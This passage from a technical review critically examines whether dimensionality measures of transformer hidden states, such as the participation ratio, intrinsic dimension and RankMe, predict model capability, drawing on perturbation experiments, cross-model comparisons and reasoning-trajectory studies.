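$$\bar D = \frac{1}{\binom N2} \sum_{i<j} \left[ 1 - \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert} \right].$$

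This measure captures what the PR ignores. Scale every state to length 1 and let $\bar u$ be the mean of the scaled states. The squared length of $\bar u$ is the average of all *N*² inner products, including each state's product with itself, so

$$\bar D = \frac{N}{N-1}\left(1-\lVert \bar u\rVert^2\right).$$

Dispersion therefore depends only on how strongly the states share a common direction, and the PR calculation subtracts that common part first. The total variance of the scaled states is also $1-\lVert \bar u\rVert^2$, and it cancels in the PR. If half the states point one way and half the opposite way, the dispersion is about 1 and the PR is 1. If all the states lie in a narrow cone but vary equally in 1,000 directions, the dispersion is close to 0 and the PR is 1,000.

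Yanhong Li and colleagues sorted 100,000 passages by perplexity and found more dispersion among the passages that a model predicted well. The pattern grew stronger in deeper layers and appeared mainly after training. But this result comes from comparing texts within one model, so it doesn't show that better models have more dispersion. On one set of reading questions that the models answered correctly, the dispersion was 0.19 in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.09 in one with 8 billion.

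They found the same trend when they repeated the analysis with the Vendi score, which is the effective rank of the scaled states without centring. They take this to mean that dispersion also reflects intrinsic dimensionality. Yet a dispersion of 0.15, which is typical for their 3-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions, means that one shared direction accounts for at least 85% of the total squared length. At that value, the Vendi score also mostly measures how much that direction dominates.

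The training experiment started GPT-2 small from random weights and added a term to its objective that rewarded a larger average cosine distance between states. In a second version, the model trained on both Wikipedia and Python code, and the term rewarded distance only between states from different sources. A third version reversed the term's sign to push the states closer together. The table gives perplexity on test data after 1,000 steps, at the learning rate that worked best for ordinary training.

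| Extra term | Test data | Ordinary training | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes all states apart | Wikipedia | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| Pushes Wikipedia and code apart | Wikipedia | 166.9 | 155.2 |
| Pushes Wikipedia and code apart | Python code | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| Squeezes all states together | Wikipedia | 83.0 | 101.7 |

The gain from pushing all states apart is about 1%. The researchers tried eleven strengths for the extra term and kept the one that did best on separate validation data, so part of this small gain could be luck. The runs were also very short, so it is unclear whether the gain would last.

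The gain of about 7% from separating Wikipedia and code is more convincing, but the separation needs hardly any extra dimensions. The separation term is largest when all the Wikipedia states point one way and all the code states point the opposite way, which takes only one dimension. The experiment is evidence that keeping two kinds of text apart helps a small model early in training.

Squeezing did the most harm, raising perplexity by more than a fifth. This suggests that a model needs some minimum spread. But the researchers set the squeezing term's strength at 0.1 for this comparison, and almost any extra term interferes with learning to predict if it is strong enough. They describe the result as support for a causal link, but also list causality as a question their study can't settle. None of the three versions was designed to change the PR.

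### Disturbing activations while the model runs

Altering hidden states directly gives the strongest evidence about cause, since the weights and the prompt stay the same and any change in the output must come from the alteration. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda did this in ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The method splits each hidden state into four parts at right angles to each other:

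- P is the part along the output vector of the token that the model is about to predict;
- D is the part in the few directions (2 to 12) that vary most between prompts, once P is gone;
- S is the part in the next few directions (4 to 16);
- F is everything else, which covers thousands of directions with little variance in each.

The participation ratio (PR) determines the number of directions in D and S, within those limits. The PR of D was about 4 on prompts with a single correct answer, so by this measure the model hardly uses F.

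Guda scrambled one part at a time at an early layer, keeping its length the same, and measured the change in next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Scrambling F gave an average divergence of 2.8, while fully rotating D gave 0.05. Halving F's length without changing its direction also gave only about 0.05. When the models wrote longer answers with F scrambled, only 6% of the answers stayed the same, but most of the changed answers were still coherent.

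Two features of the design exaggerate the importance of low-variance directions. First, F has far more directions than D, and in a model 4,096 wide, scrambling D has nearly twenty times as much effect per direction as scrambling F. Second, F contains most of the mean across prompts, because the method subtracts the mean to find D and S but leaves it in the hidden states. Scrambling F therefore destroys a large constant offset as well as many small variations, and later layers may depend on that offset even though it carries no information about the prompt.

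Another test largely avoids the second problem. As the models generated text, Guda replaced F at a layer about 70% of the way through each model with F from the previous token. Much of F stays constant from token to token (30% to 82% of its total squared length, depending on the model), and the swap barely changes this part. Even so, every answer from every model diverged from the original by the second generated token. The low-variance directions therefore carry information that the model has to update at each step.

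High-variance directions still have more effect per direction. When Guda rotated 12 directions of D at every step, also at about 70% depth, 64% of answers changed at the first token, and 42% of the answers became a different kind of response, such as writing advice in place of a story. Rotating 16 directions of S changed 28% of answers at the first token, and 9% became a different kind of response. Rotating 12 random directions had the weakest effect. These results support the PR's greater weighting of high-variance directions, but a PR of 4 doesn't mean that a model could work with only four directions.

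The number of directions a model needs probably lies between its PR and its width. Sarfati and colleagues' 256 directions were nearly enough for GPT-2 medium, so a model can do without many of its weakest ones. Guda's disturbances can show which directions a working model relies on, but not that a higher PR would make it more capable, because they damage existing information and don't add useful directions.

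## Comparisons across layers and across models

Another way to test the claim about capacity is to compare trained networks, or the layers of one network, and check whether dimensionality and performance rise together. These comparisons are observational, so any other difference between the networks could explain the result. Some find that higher dimensionality accompanies better performance, some find the opposite, and some find no link.

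### A peak in the middle layers

Cheng and colleagues chose five models of nearly equal size: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. Each has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so neither depth nor width can explain the differences between them. They drew 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three text collections (books, Wikipedia and the Pile), split the passages into groups of 10,000, and estimated the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the last-token states at every layer.

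In four of the models, the intrinsic dimension climbs from about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly back down by layer 20. In OPT, the peak comes later, at layers 17 to 23. All five models have a second peak near the end, lower than the first except in OLMo, where the two are equally high.

Two controls show that the main peak needs both training and coherent text. When the researchers shuffled the words, the ID stayed low at every layer. In Pythia, the peak was absent before training and grew as training went on. In the artificial-grammar experiments, however, Pythia's ID fell early in training, so the direction of change may depend on the text or the stage of training. The controls can't show that the number of dimensions really rises, which Schulte and Rügamer argue is impossible.

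### What the peak layers encode

Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the states at each depth to find out what information they contain. Two tasks tested surface properties of a sentence, namely its length and whether it contains a particular word. Accuracy on length dropped sharply from the start of the peak or just before it. Accuracy on word content fell in the early layers and recovered somewhat after the peak. Three other tasks tested structure and meaning, such as spotting wrong word order or a word that makes no sense in its context. Accuracy on these was generally highest within the peak.

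They also compared how the layers arrange the passages. Take each passage's nearest neighbour in layer *A*, and find where that neighbour ranks among all the passages by distance in layer *B*. If $r_i$ is this rank for passage *i*, the information imbalance is

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i .$$

The imbalance is close to 0 if neighbours in *A* are also neighbours in *B*, and about 1 if they are unrelated. With 10,000 passages and an average rank of 500, it is 0.1. The imbalance from each layer to the first was highest around the ID peak, so passages that were close together in the peak layers were often far apart at the input. Between models, however, the peak layers predicted each other's neighbours well. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest IDs, predicted the other models' neighbours better than the other models predicted theirs.

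This asymmetry is the study's best evidence that a higher ID means richer states, but it comes from only two models. Results from later layers are evidence against that interpretation. Linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments reached their best accuracy within the ID peak and kept it in later layers as the ID fell, so their accuracy did not depend on whatever those layers lost.

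Antonello and Cheng (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, used each layer's states to predict fMRI responses to language. Layers with a higher ID predicted the responses better, with a correlation of 0.85 between ID and prediction performance. In Pythia 6.9B, both peaked at layer 13, and the two peaks settled there together during training, so the match is not a fixed effect of a layer's position. However, neighbouring layers have similar states, so 30 or so layers amount to far fewer than 30 independent observations.

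### Does the peak predict performance?

Cheng and colleagues also asked whether the peak is related to how well a whole model predicts text. Across all pairings of the five models with the three text collections, they correlated average surprisal with the peak's height and onset. Higher peaks tended to go with lower surprisal, but the correlation of −0.46 could easily be chance (*p* = 0.09). Peaks that began earlier also went with lower surprisal, and this correlation was stronger (0.65, *p* = 0.01). The researchers suggest that a model that finishes analysing its input sooner has more layers left to refine its prediction.

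The *p*-values are calculated as if the 15 pairs were independent, but the pairs come from only five models. With five independent models, only a perfect rank correlation would give a two-sided *p*-value below 0.05. Four of the five peaks begin within about a layer of one another, so most of the spread in timing comes from OPT.

The text collections are a further problem because Pythia trained on the Pile, which lowers its surprisal there for reasons unrelated to geometry. Genre also affects ID, as the comparison of scientific prose with fiction showed, so differences between collections could produce part of either correlation. The link between timing and performance is plausible, and the similar size of the models counts in its favour, but testing it would take many more models.

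### Spectral entropy and the best layer

A text embedding is a vector that represents a whole passage and is used to search, sort or compare passages. Developers usually take it from a model's last layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer on 32 embedding tasks, including sorting banking questions by topic, grouping research papers and finding duplicate questions. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

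To explain this, the researchers computed seven measures at each layer, including prompt entropy (the matrix entropy of the token states of a single text) and dataset entropy (the same quantity for the average states of many texts). In Pythia 410M, the rank correlation with task scores was strongly negative for every measure except one, so layers with lower entropy and lower effective rank tended to score higher. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) similarly reports a correlation of −0.43 between the prompt entropy of Llama 3's layers, from the second onwards, and performance on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

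A correlation of that size would make entropy a poor tool for choosing a layer. If it is an ordinary linear correlation, entropy accounts for less than a fifth of the variation between layers. Even in Pythia, the strongest relationships involved three other measures. DiME and InfoNCE compare the vectors for two misspelled copies of the same text, and curvature is the average angle by which the token trajectory turns from one step to the next.

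Other models in the study weaken the case further. Entropy varied much less across the layers of Mamba, a state space model, than across those of Pythia, yet Mamba's middle layers also outperformed its last. Prompt entropy rose in one version of Llama 3 8B adapted to produce better embeddings and fell in another, so a developer relying on entropy would not know whether to look for a high or a low value.

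In image models, Skean and colleagues found a possible common cause for the dip in entropy at the middle layers and the usefulness of those layers. In four networks that do not predict an image sequentially, accuracy kept rising up to the last layers. A fifth, AIM, predicts each image patch from the patches before it, much as a language model predicts the next token. Its entropy dipped in the middle layers, where its accuracy peaked. If sequential prediction causes both the dip and the higher accuracy, the dip may not be what makes the middle layers useful.

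The dip may also have little to do with most tokens. The formula for prompt entropy does not subtract the mean, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues traced dips of this kind mainly to the very large norm of the first token's hidden state. The middle layers can therefore be both a low-entropy valley and a high-dimensional phase, because the valley appears across the tokens of a prompt, including the first, while the ID peak appears across the last-token states of many prompts.

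According to one theorem in the study, the effective rank computed from singular values never exceeds the exponential of the matrix entropy. This is false for a spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1, where the effective rank is 89 and the exponential of the matrix entropy is 20. The proof assumes that the singular values and their squares both add up to 1, which is possible only if there is a single nonzero value. The layer-by-layer measurements do not depend on this theorem.

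### RankMe and the case for high rank

Spectral measures have their best record of predicting performance in image networks that learn without labels. Developers of these networks often have no labelled images for telling good training runs from bad ones, so Garrido and colleagues proposed RankMe, which they justified with Cover's theorem. They trained 110 networks of the same basic design, using five training methods and many settings, and fitted linear classifiers to the networks' outputs on 11 image collections.

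Among networks trained with the same method, those with a higher RankMe score generally classified images better, and the trend was clearest for a method called DINO. Developers could vary one setting at a time, keep the run with the highest score, and get most of the accuracy they would have achieved by using labels to choose. The result held when the researchers replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network or a nearest-neighbour rule.

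Garrido and colleagues conclude that high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. Their clearest exception is StanfordCars, a set of car photographs, on which the best network trained with the VICReg method did not have the highest rank, though full-rank networks still did well. On EuroSat, a set of satellite images, all the networks scored so similarly that no relationship was visible.

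Size cannot explain these results, because all the networks share a design. But several of the settings the researchers varied directly control how far training spreads states apart, so a low score often means that this part of training failed. RankMe may therefore be better at detecting collapse than at ranking healthy networks. The PR of Oskin's eight language models showed the same pattern.

In *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, Elmoznino and Bonner (2024) used image networks of different designs to predict how the visual cortex of monkeys and people responds to pictures. Networks with higher effective dimensionality predicted the responses to new pictures better and learned new categories of object more easily. Both tests fit a simple readout to fixed activations, a setting in which the theory of linear readouts predicts a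 clear advantage for extra dimensions. Neither test measures how well the networks perform the task they were trained on.

### The participation ratio of untrained networks

Some engineers use the participation ratio (PR) as a measure of capacity in the design of new networks. Architecture search tests thousands of possible designs automatically, and training each one is expensive, so researchers look for scores that they can compute before training. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InTrain*, define the "geometric capacity" of an image network with *L* layers as

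$$\gamma = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log \mathrm{PR}_\ell ,$$

where $\mathrm{PR}_\ell$ is the PR of the activations at layer $\ell$. They feed the untrained network 64 images of random noise to compute it. Because the score is a sum of logarithms, it treats capacity as a product, so one layer with a very low PR pulls down the total.

The researchers tested the score on a public benchmark of 15,625 small network designs with known accuracy after training. They then combined it with a measure of how evenly the gradient, the training signal, reaches the network's weights. The table compares these scores with FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a network performs. Kendall's τ depends on how many pairs of designs a score puts in the right order, and a τ of 0.61 means it orders about 80% of pairs correctly.

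| Score | Kendall's τ | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| PR alone | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gradient measure alone | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| PR combined with the gradient measure | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| FLOPs alone | 0.62 | 0.80 |

The figures for FLOPs are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. FLOPs were a weaker predictor on two harder image sets, with a τ of 0.59 and 0.55. The PR score is a good predictor, but only about as good as counting operations. It partly measures size, because more layers add terms to the sum and more channels raise the ceiling on each term. Showing that dimensionality matters beyond size would require comparing designs that need the same number of operations.

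Zhou and colleagues' study comes closer than the others covered here to measuring architectural expressivity with a participation ratio (PR), because neither training nor real data affects its result. For the same reason, the finding doesn't transfer to trained models, whose PR depends on their weights and on the text.

### Final-layer dimension and correct answers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (2019), Ansuini, Laio and colleagues found that ID first rises and then falls through the layers of image classifiers. Networks with a lower ID in the last hidden layer were more accurate on new images. The theory of class manifolds gives a likely reason. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so its last layer can discard the differences between two photographs of a panda, which lowers the ID. RankMe's networks learned without labels and had to serve many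 later tasks, which might need those differences.

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of last-token activations in 28 open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions about school subjects, news topics, sentiment, and cause and effect. The estimates mostly lay between 5 and 37, in models with widths of 768 to 4,096. To find the layer at which each model settled on an answer, they applied its output matrix to the hidden states of every layer and checked whether the highest-scoring token was correct.

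The rise and fall in intrinsic dimension (ID) was clearest in the feed-forward output that each layer adds to the residual stream. The ID of the residual stream itself changed more smoothly. For most models, accuracy began to climb at or just after the peak in the ID of the feed-forward output. But when Pythia models did simple arithmetic, the accuracy of the larger ones began to climb just after a low point in ID. Joshi and colleagues treat the link between compression and decisions as correlational, not causal.

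In the Llama family, models with a lower final-layer ID tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation varied greatly between data sets. The correlation disappeared when the comparison included all the models that beat the baseline. Joshi and colleagues call final-layer ID a "very weak" proxy for how well a model generalises. They also report that larger models tend to have a lower final-layer ID. Larger Llama models are generally more accurate too, so size alone could produce the correlation within the family.

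The prompt can have a similar effect without any change to the model. Putting more worked examples before the question lowered the final-layer ID across the 28 models. In arithmetic tests with up to 50 examples, accuracy usually rose as well in the Pythia models, although it fell in some smaller ones after a certain number of examples. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so when a model is confident in its answers, its final states can gather into a few clusters, one for each letter. Low final-layer ID is then a sign of confidence, whether or not the answers are correct.

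### Does a wider model use more dimensions?

If dimensionality measured capacity, it should be higher in larger models, which usually perform better. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) compared a small and a larger model from each of three families, GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and widths from 768 to 2,048. Across the layers, the intrinsic dimension was only 1–3% of the width. Since 3% of 768 is 23 and 1% of 2,048 is 20, this range is consistent with a peak of about 20 in every model. Similarly, Guda cites a 2023 study in which the intrinsic dimension of three OPT models stayed at around ten as the width quadrupled from 1,024 to 4,096.

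*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda) reports the largest comparison, covering 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and widths of 2,880 to 8,192. It separates the few directions with the highest variance (D) from the next few (S) and the remainder (F). On short questions with one correct answer, PR averaged 4.0 for D and 10.5 for S across the ten instruction-tuned models, and neither correlated significantly with width. Llama 70B is twice as wide as Llama 8B and more capable, but the PR of D was 4.0 in both, and the PR of F was 40 in the smaller model and 36 in the larger.

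The correlation between the PR of D and width was 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, so ten models are too few to rule out a trend. The data do rule out growth in proportion to width, since the two models with the widest hidden states had an ordinary PR, and GPT-OSS 120B, one of the two narrowest, had the highest PR of F.

The number of prompts matters too. Guda used 224 question prompts, 96 openings for open-ended writing and 84 prompts in varied languages and formats. The law for small samples gives the true PR that would produce each measured value:

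| Prompts | Part of the hidden state | Measured PR across models | PR implied by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 questions | D | about 4 | about 4.1 |
| 224 questions | F | 33 to 65 | 39 to 92 |
| 96 openings | D | 5.9 to 23.4 | 6.3 to 31 |
| 96 openings | F | 33 to 51 | 50 to 109 |
| 84 varied prompts | F | 28 to 47 | 42 to 107 |

Sample size hardly affects the PR of D on the questions. For F, the true values could be about twice the measured ones, and the differences between models could be larger than measured.

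The law also assumes that the prompts are independent, but the 224 prompts are 14 questions, each in 16 wordings. The wordings combine four yes-or-no changes, such as whether an irrelevant preamble comes first. Guda reports that D varies with the wording and S with the question. If each of the four changes shifted the hidden state by the same amount in its own direction, D would have a PR of exactly 4. Fourteen questions can span at most 13 directions, so the average of 10.5 for S is close to its maximum. Both values may therefore reflect the prompts rather than the models. Guda reaches a similar conclusion from the open-ended prompts, where the PR of D was more than three times as high. But prompts with four changes in wording cannot show whether a wider model could distinguish four hundred such changes.

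Guda's definition of D also lowers its PR. The method computes the PR of the whole cloud (apart from the part along the predicted token), keeps that many leading components, and computes the PR of those alone. For the spectrum with one eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred of 1, the first PR is about 4, and the PR of the four leading components is only 1.06.

With the Pythia models, a researcher could support the claim that larger models use more dimensions by reporting component counts, or the opposite claim by reporting ID. Researchers who want to test whether dimensionality predicts performance therefore have to fix the measure, the layer and the texts before they look at the models' scores. They also need several models of each size to separate the effect of dimensionality from that of scale.

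### Models that these comparisons leave out

All the language-model comparisons in this section used models with public weights, because outsiders cannot compute a spectrum without the hidden states. Cheng and colleagues' five models date from 2022 to 2024, and Mabrok's six are older or much smaller. The largest models are in Guda's set: Llama 70B, Qwen 72B and GPT-OSS 120B. None of these studies covers the strongest commercial models, because companies do not release their weights.

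## Observations of trajectories during step-by-step reasoning

Most comparisons between models used prompt clouds, with one hidden state for each text. Reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, and researchers can record the hidden state at each token. These recordings come closest to showing how many dimensions a model uses while it works. However, neighbouring states resemble one another, and this alone can make the measured dimension low.

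### Paths through generated answers

Ma and colleagues gave language models questions from the "Other" category of the MMLU knowledge test and allowed answers of up to 15,000 tokens. They tested Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion), Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) and Qwen models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 to 32 billion). At each step, the researchers recorded the newest token's state at every layer. They subtracted each answer's mean and estimated the intrinsic dimension (ID) with the "tight" estimator, which uses each state's 20 nearest neighbours and the distances between those neighbours.

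The intrinsic dimension (ID) fell through the layers and levelled off, often below ten. It fell more slowly and less steadily in weaker or older models. But models with lower IDs did not reliably reason better, and some of the most compressed models did worse than less compressed ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that low dimensionality is necessary for good reasoning but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is weaker, because they tested no model without low-dimensional paths.

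One of the paper's controls shuffled the order of the tokens in each recorded trajectory before recalculating the ID. The ID depends only on the distances between points, so shuffling cannot change it. The paper reports that none of its controls reproduced the compact paths, but this cannot be true of the shuffling control as described. The other controls used weakly structured prompts or cut long answers short, and neither excluded neighbouring tokens from the distance calculations.

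### What resemblance between neighbouring tokens can produce

Consider again a path on which each state keeps a fraction *ρ* of the previous one and adds a new random vector, in a space of thousands of dimensions. The squared distance between two states *m* tokens apart is then proportional to $1-\rho^m$, so a state's 20 nearest neighbours are, with few exceptions, the ten states before it and the ten after it. For these distances, the maximum-likelihood estimator gives

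$$\hat d = \frac{19}{\sum_{m=1}^{9}\log\frac{1-\rho^{10}}{1-\rho^m}} .$$

The estimated ID is about 7 for *ρ* = 0.7 and about 3 for *ρ* = 0.9. It falls to 2.4 as *ρ* approaches 1 and the path becomes a random walk. Given enough time, every path except the random walk would spread evenly over all dimensions of the space. This estimator would therefore give an ID below ten for a path with no low-dimensional structure, provided that neighbouring states are similar enough.

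The tight estimator would give somewhat different numbers, but it relies on the same 20 neighbours. Ma and colleagues do not describe a Theiler window, which would exclude pairs of states close together in time. Including such pairs could also explain why the ID falls with depth. Early layers mostly represent the current token, which usually differs from the one before it. Later layers add context that neighbouring tokens share, which makes those tokens' states more alike.

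### A combined score

Because ID alone did not predict performance, Ma and colleagues combined three quantities into a "reasoning health" score:

$$\mathcal H = \log(D_{\text{world}})\cdot\frac{V}{\exp(0.1\,D_{\text{stim}})} .$$

$D_{\text{stim}}$ is the ID of the paths at the final layer. $D_{\text{world}}$ is the ID of the table of token embeddings, which Ma and colleagues call the model's expressive capacity. $V$ is the information volume, which they define as

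$$V = \tfrac12\log\det\!\Big(I+\frac{d}{T}\,ZZ^{\top}\Big) = \tfrac12\sum_i \log(1+d\lambda_i),$$

where $Z$ holds the centred states of one answer, *d* is the width, *T* is the number of tokens and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the *i*-th principal direction.

The rank correlation between this score and published results exceeded 0.9 on every benchmark. The full score correlated more strongly with the results than ID alone or ID combined with $V$ did. The researchers fixed the constant 0.1 in advance for all models rather than tuning it to the benchmarks. With that constant, a rise in path ID from 5 to 10 lowers the score by 39%. The expressive-capacity term changes less, since raising $D_{\text{world}}$ from 1,000 to 8,000 raises its logarithm only from 6.9 to 9.0.

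Information volume probably affects the score most, and it depends heavily on size. Its sum has one term for each direction in which the states vary, and the number of directions cannot exceed the model's width or the number of tokens minus one. Suppose two models, 1,000 and 4,000 wide, each write 2,000 tokens, and their states have a variance of 1 in every available direction. The narrow model's $V$ is about 3,450 and the wide model's is about 8,290. If both have the same path ID and an embedding ID equal to their width, the wide model's score is 2.9 times as high, although the example assumes nothing about how well either model reasons.

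Larger models also tend to do better on benchmarks, so a score that mostly measured size could still have a high rank correlation with performance. The paper does not compare the score with the number of parameters, the width or the length of the answers, which would be needed to rule this out. It also does not state how many models the correlations cover, though there would be about twenty if it included every standard size in the ranges it lists. These come from only four related families, in which the ranking by performance is likely to follow size closely.

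Ma and colleagues also found that $V$ rises with depth as ID falls, which they interpret as the model discarding noise while amplifying relevant information. A simpler explanation is that the state vectors get longer. Doubling the length of every vector adds about 0.7 to $V$ for each direction with appreciable variance and leaves the ID unchanged. Fernando and Guitchounts found that activations in Llama 3.1 8B grow through the layers.

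A further experiment tested whether expressive capacity keeps paths compact. The researchers divided the questions into 13 types and added one type at a time. The ID rose as the questions became more varied, and it rose more slowly in models with a higher $D_{\text{world}}$. The steady rise suggests that the calculation pooled states from different questions, since an average over separate answers would have no reason to rise steadily as types are added. If so, the ID measures differences between questions as well as the shape of each path.

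### Two measurements of the embedding table

Ma and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension (ID) of the embedding table was close to the full width in every model. In *Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings*, Kataiwa, Hakaze and Ohki (2025) found that it was far below the full width in the Pythia models. They defined redundancy as the difference between the width and the ID, divided by the width.

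| Pythia model (parameters) | Width | ID of the embedding table | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 128 | 35 | 72% |
| 410 million | 1,024 | 25 | 98% |
| 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 34 | 99% |
| 12 billion | 5,120 | 122 | 98% |

Part of this redundancy comes from the estimator. Kataiwa and colleagues used the maximum-likelihood method with five neighbours, and it gave them an ID of 130 for 100,000 random vectors that filled 300 dimensions. Even a table with no redundancy would therefore have appeared 57% redundant. The shortfall grows with dimension and would be much larger at a width of 5,120. Some of the redundancy is still real, because three trained 300-wide word tables had IDs of only 13 to 25.

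For at least one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the methods must be responsible for the disagreement. Both studies tested it, and Jaca and colleagues found that the correlation dimension of its embedding table was far below that of random vectors of the same width. The studies share no other models, so the rest of the disagreement could reflect a difference between Pythia and the newer families.

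A neighbour-based estimate close to a width of thousands is surprising, because such estimators usually fall well short of the true dimension in large spaces. One possible cause is that Ma and colleagues take the plain average of the local estimates, while Kataiwa and colleagues average their inverses and then invert the result. If four points have local estimates of 50 and a fifth has 10,000, the first method gives 2,040 and the second gives 62. The printed formula for the tight estimator can't show whether this is the cause, because it divides by zero whenever a pair includes the central point, so the software must have calculated something else.

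The choice of method also changes which model has more "expressive capacity" in this sense. Kataiwa and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of 35.3 for the smallest Pythia model and 34.2 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This gives the smaller model slightly more expressive capacity, though few people would call it more capable.

### The opening of a solution and the state before it

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, measured ID while models solved problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. They pooled the states from answers to 50 problems, each limited to 30 tokens, so each layer had at most 1,500 states. The estimated ID dipped in the middle layers of their main test model, Qwen3-8B, and of four other models.

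Thirty tokens is only about a sentence, so these paths cover the opening of a solution and often stop before much of the arithmetic. The researchers compared each state with its 20 nearest neighbours. Each answer supplied up to 30 states, so many of those neighbours could be nearby tokens from the same answer. Similarity between nearby tokens could therefore produce low dimensionality estimates in this study too. It would explain the dip only if it were strongest in the middle layers, which is possible but untested.

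The same study has more direct evidence, independent of the ID estimate, about what the middle layers compute. The researchers wrote sequences that followed the same rule in two vocabularies, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". They trained a linear classifier to recognise the rules in one vocabulary and tested it on the other. This classifier worked best on what the middle layers add to the residual stream, where classifiers that identified the last visible word did worse. This supports the view that the middle layers represent abstract rules.

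*Intention Collapse* measures activations at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning begins, and computes a participation ratio (PR) across 200 questions. The PR therefore describes how activations vary between prompts, not how they change during reasoning. The paper compares three instructions (answer directly, think step by step, or ramble without solving the problem) in three models on three benchmarks.

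Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 19% to 79.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 11% to 50% for Mistral 7B. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell in all three models. The paper lists accuracy and the entropy of the next-token probabilities for each combination, but not the PR, so it does not show whether a higher PR went with better answers. Entropy did not change consistently with accuracy, since it rose in Llama and fell in Mistral while both improved on GSM8K.

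The paper's overall PR is an average across layers, weighted by each layer's total variance, so layers with large activations dominate it. The overall PR can therefore change even if most layers' PRs do not.

### Chaos in generated text

Jaca and colleagues studied whether a model's generation is chaotic, meaning that tiny initial changes lead to very different paths. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and always selected the most probable next token, so that identical inputs gave identical outputs. They then made very small random changes to the prompt's embeddings.

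In about 90% of the pairs of runs, the two outputs were identical at first and the hidden states stayed close. Then one token differed, and the paths quickly separated. The distance between them grew in jumps, not smoothly and exponentially as in textbook chaos, so the researchers could not reliably estimate a growth rate. The output is therefore sensitive to small changes, but we can infer little from this about how many dimensions the path uses.

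Jaca and colleagues also measured the correlation dimension of the paths. First-layer states behaved like random vectors, apart from exact repeats when a word occurred again. Last-layer states gave plots consistent with a much lower dimension. They treat this as a sign of structure rather than a precise dimension, because the value depends on how they measure distance.

Their formula excludes only the comparison of a state with itself, so it includes comparisons between neighbouring tokens. In their plots, the last-layer states stay within one region for long stretches before jumping to another, often when the topic changes. Tokens close together in the text therefore have similar states, which alone can lower the estimate.

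Similarity between neighbouring tokens may not be enough to explain the low-dimensional pattern in the last layer. The pattern broke down when the model chose its words with some randomness, although neighbouring tokens presumably still resembled one another. Repetition may be part of the explanation, since the researchers saw regular patterns when the model wrote lists or reused a template, and random choices interrupt such repetition. If so, the low dimension would reflect repetitive text more than the way the model reasons.

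### Paths through the layers

Fernando and Guitchounts followed the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They pooled the states from all passages and layers and plotted them on the first two principal components, where the average path curved smoothly. Later layers needed fewer components than early ones to explain the same share of the variance. They suggest that the dimensionality may be low because processing ordinary Wikipedia text is an easy task.

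A random walk produces a similar curve, so the plot is weak evidence of structure. In a second experiment, the researchers moved the state to other points on the plane at several depths and let the remaining layers run. The path tended to return towards its original course after a shift in the middle layers, but often did not after a shift at the first layer or near the end. A random walk would keep the displacement, so the return must come from the trained layers. However, this experiment used only one prompt.

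According to Jaca and colleagues, a follow-up by the same two researchers, *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026), found that deeper layers funnel small disturbances into fewer and fewer directions. A low-dimensional path alone can't show how a model responds to such changes in its state.

Sarfati and colleagues fitted an equation to the paths of thousands of text chunks through GPT-2 medium. It predicts a token's state *τ* layers later from its state at layer *t*:

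$$x(t+\tau) = R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^{\top}x(t) + w .$$

The matrix $R(t)^{\top}$ rewrites the state in terms of the principal directions at layer *t*. The matrix $\Lambda$ stretches or shrinks it along each direction, and $R(t+\tau)$ rotates the result into the principal directions at layer $t+\tau$. The remaining error $w$ behaves like random noise with mean zero and variance $0.64\,e^{0.18(t+\tau)}$ in each coordinate, which grows by about 20% per layer.

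Clouds of states simulated from a continuous version of this equation closely matched the real ones. The random part needs only two numbers, but the researchers take the rotations and stretches from the data at every layer. The equation is a simple description of how the cloud moves, but it does not confine the states to a few dimensions, because the noise spreads equally over all 1,024 coordinates. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar equation for the states of successive sentences, but in a reduced space because the full one is impractical. The low dimension there is therefore partly a modelling choice.

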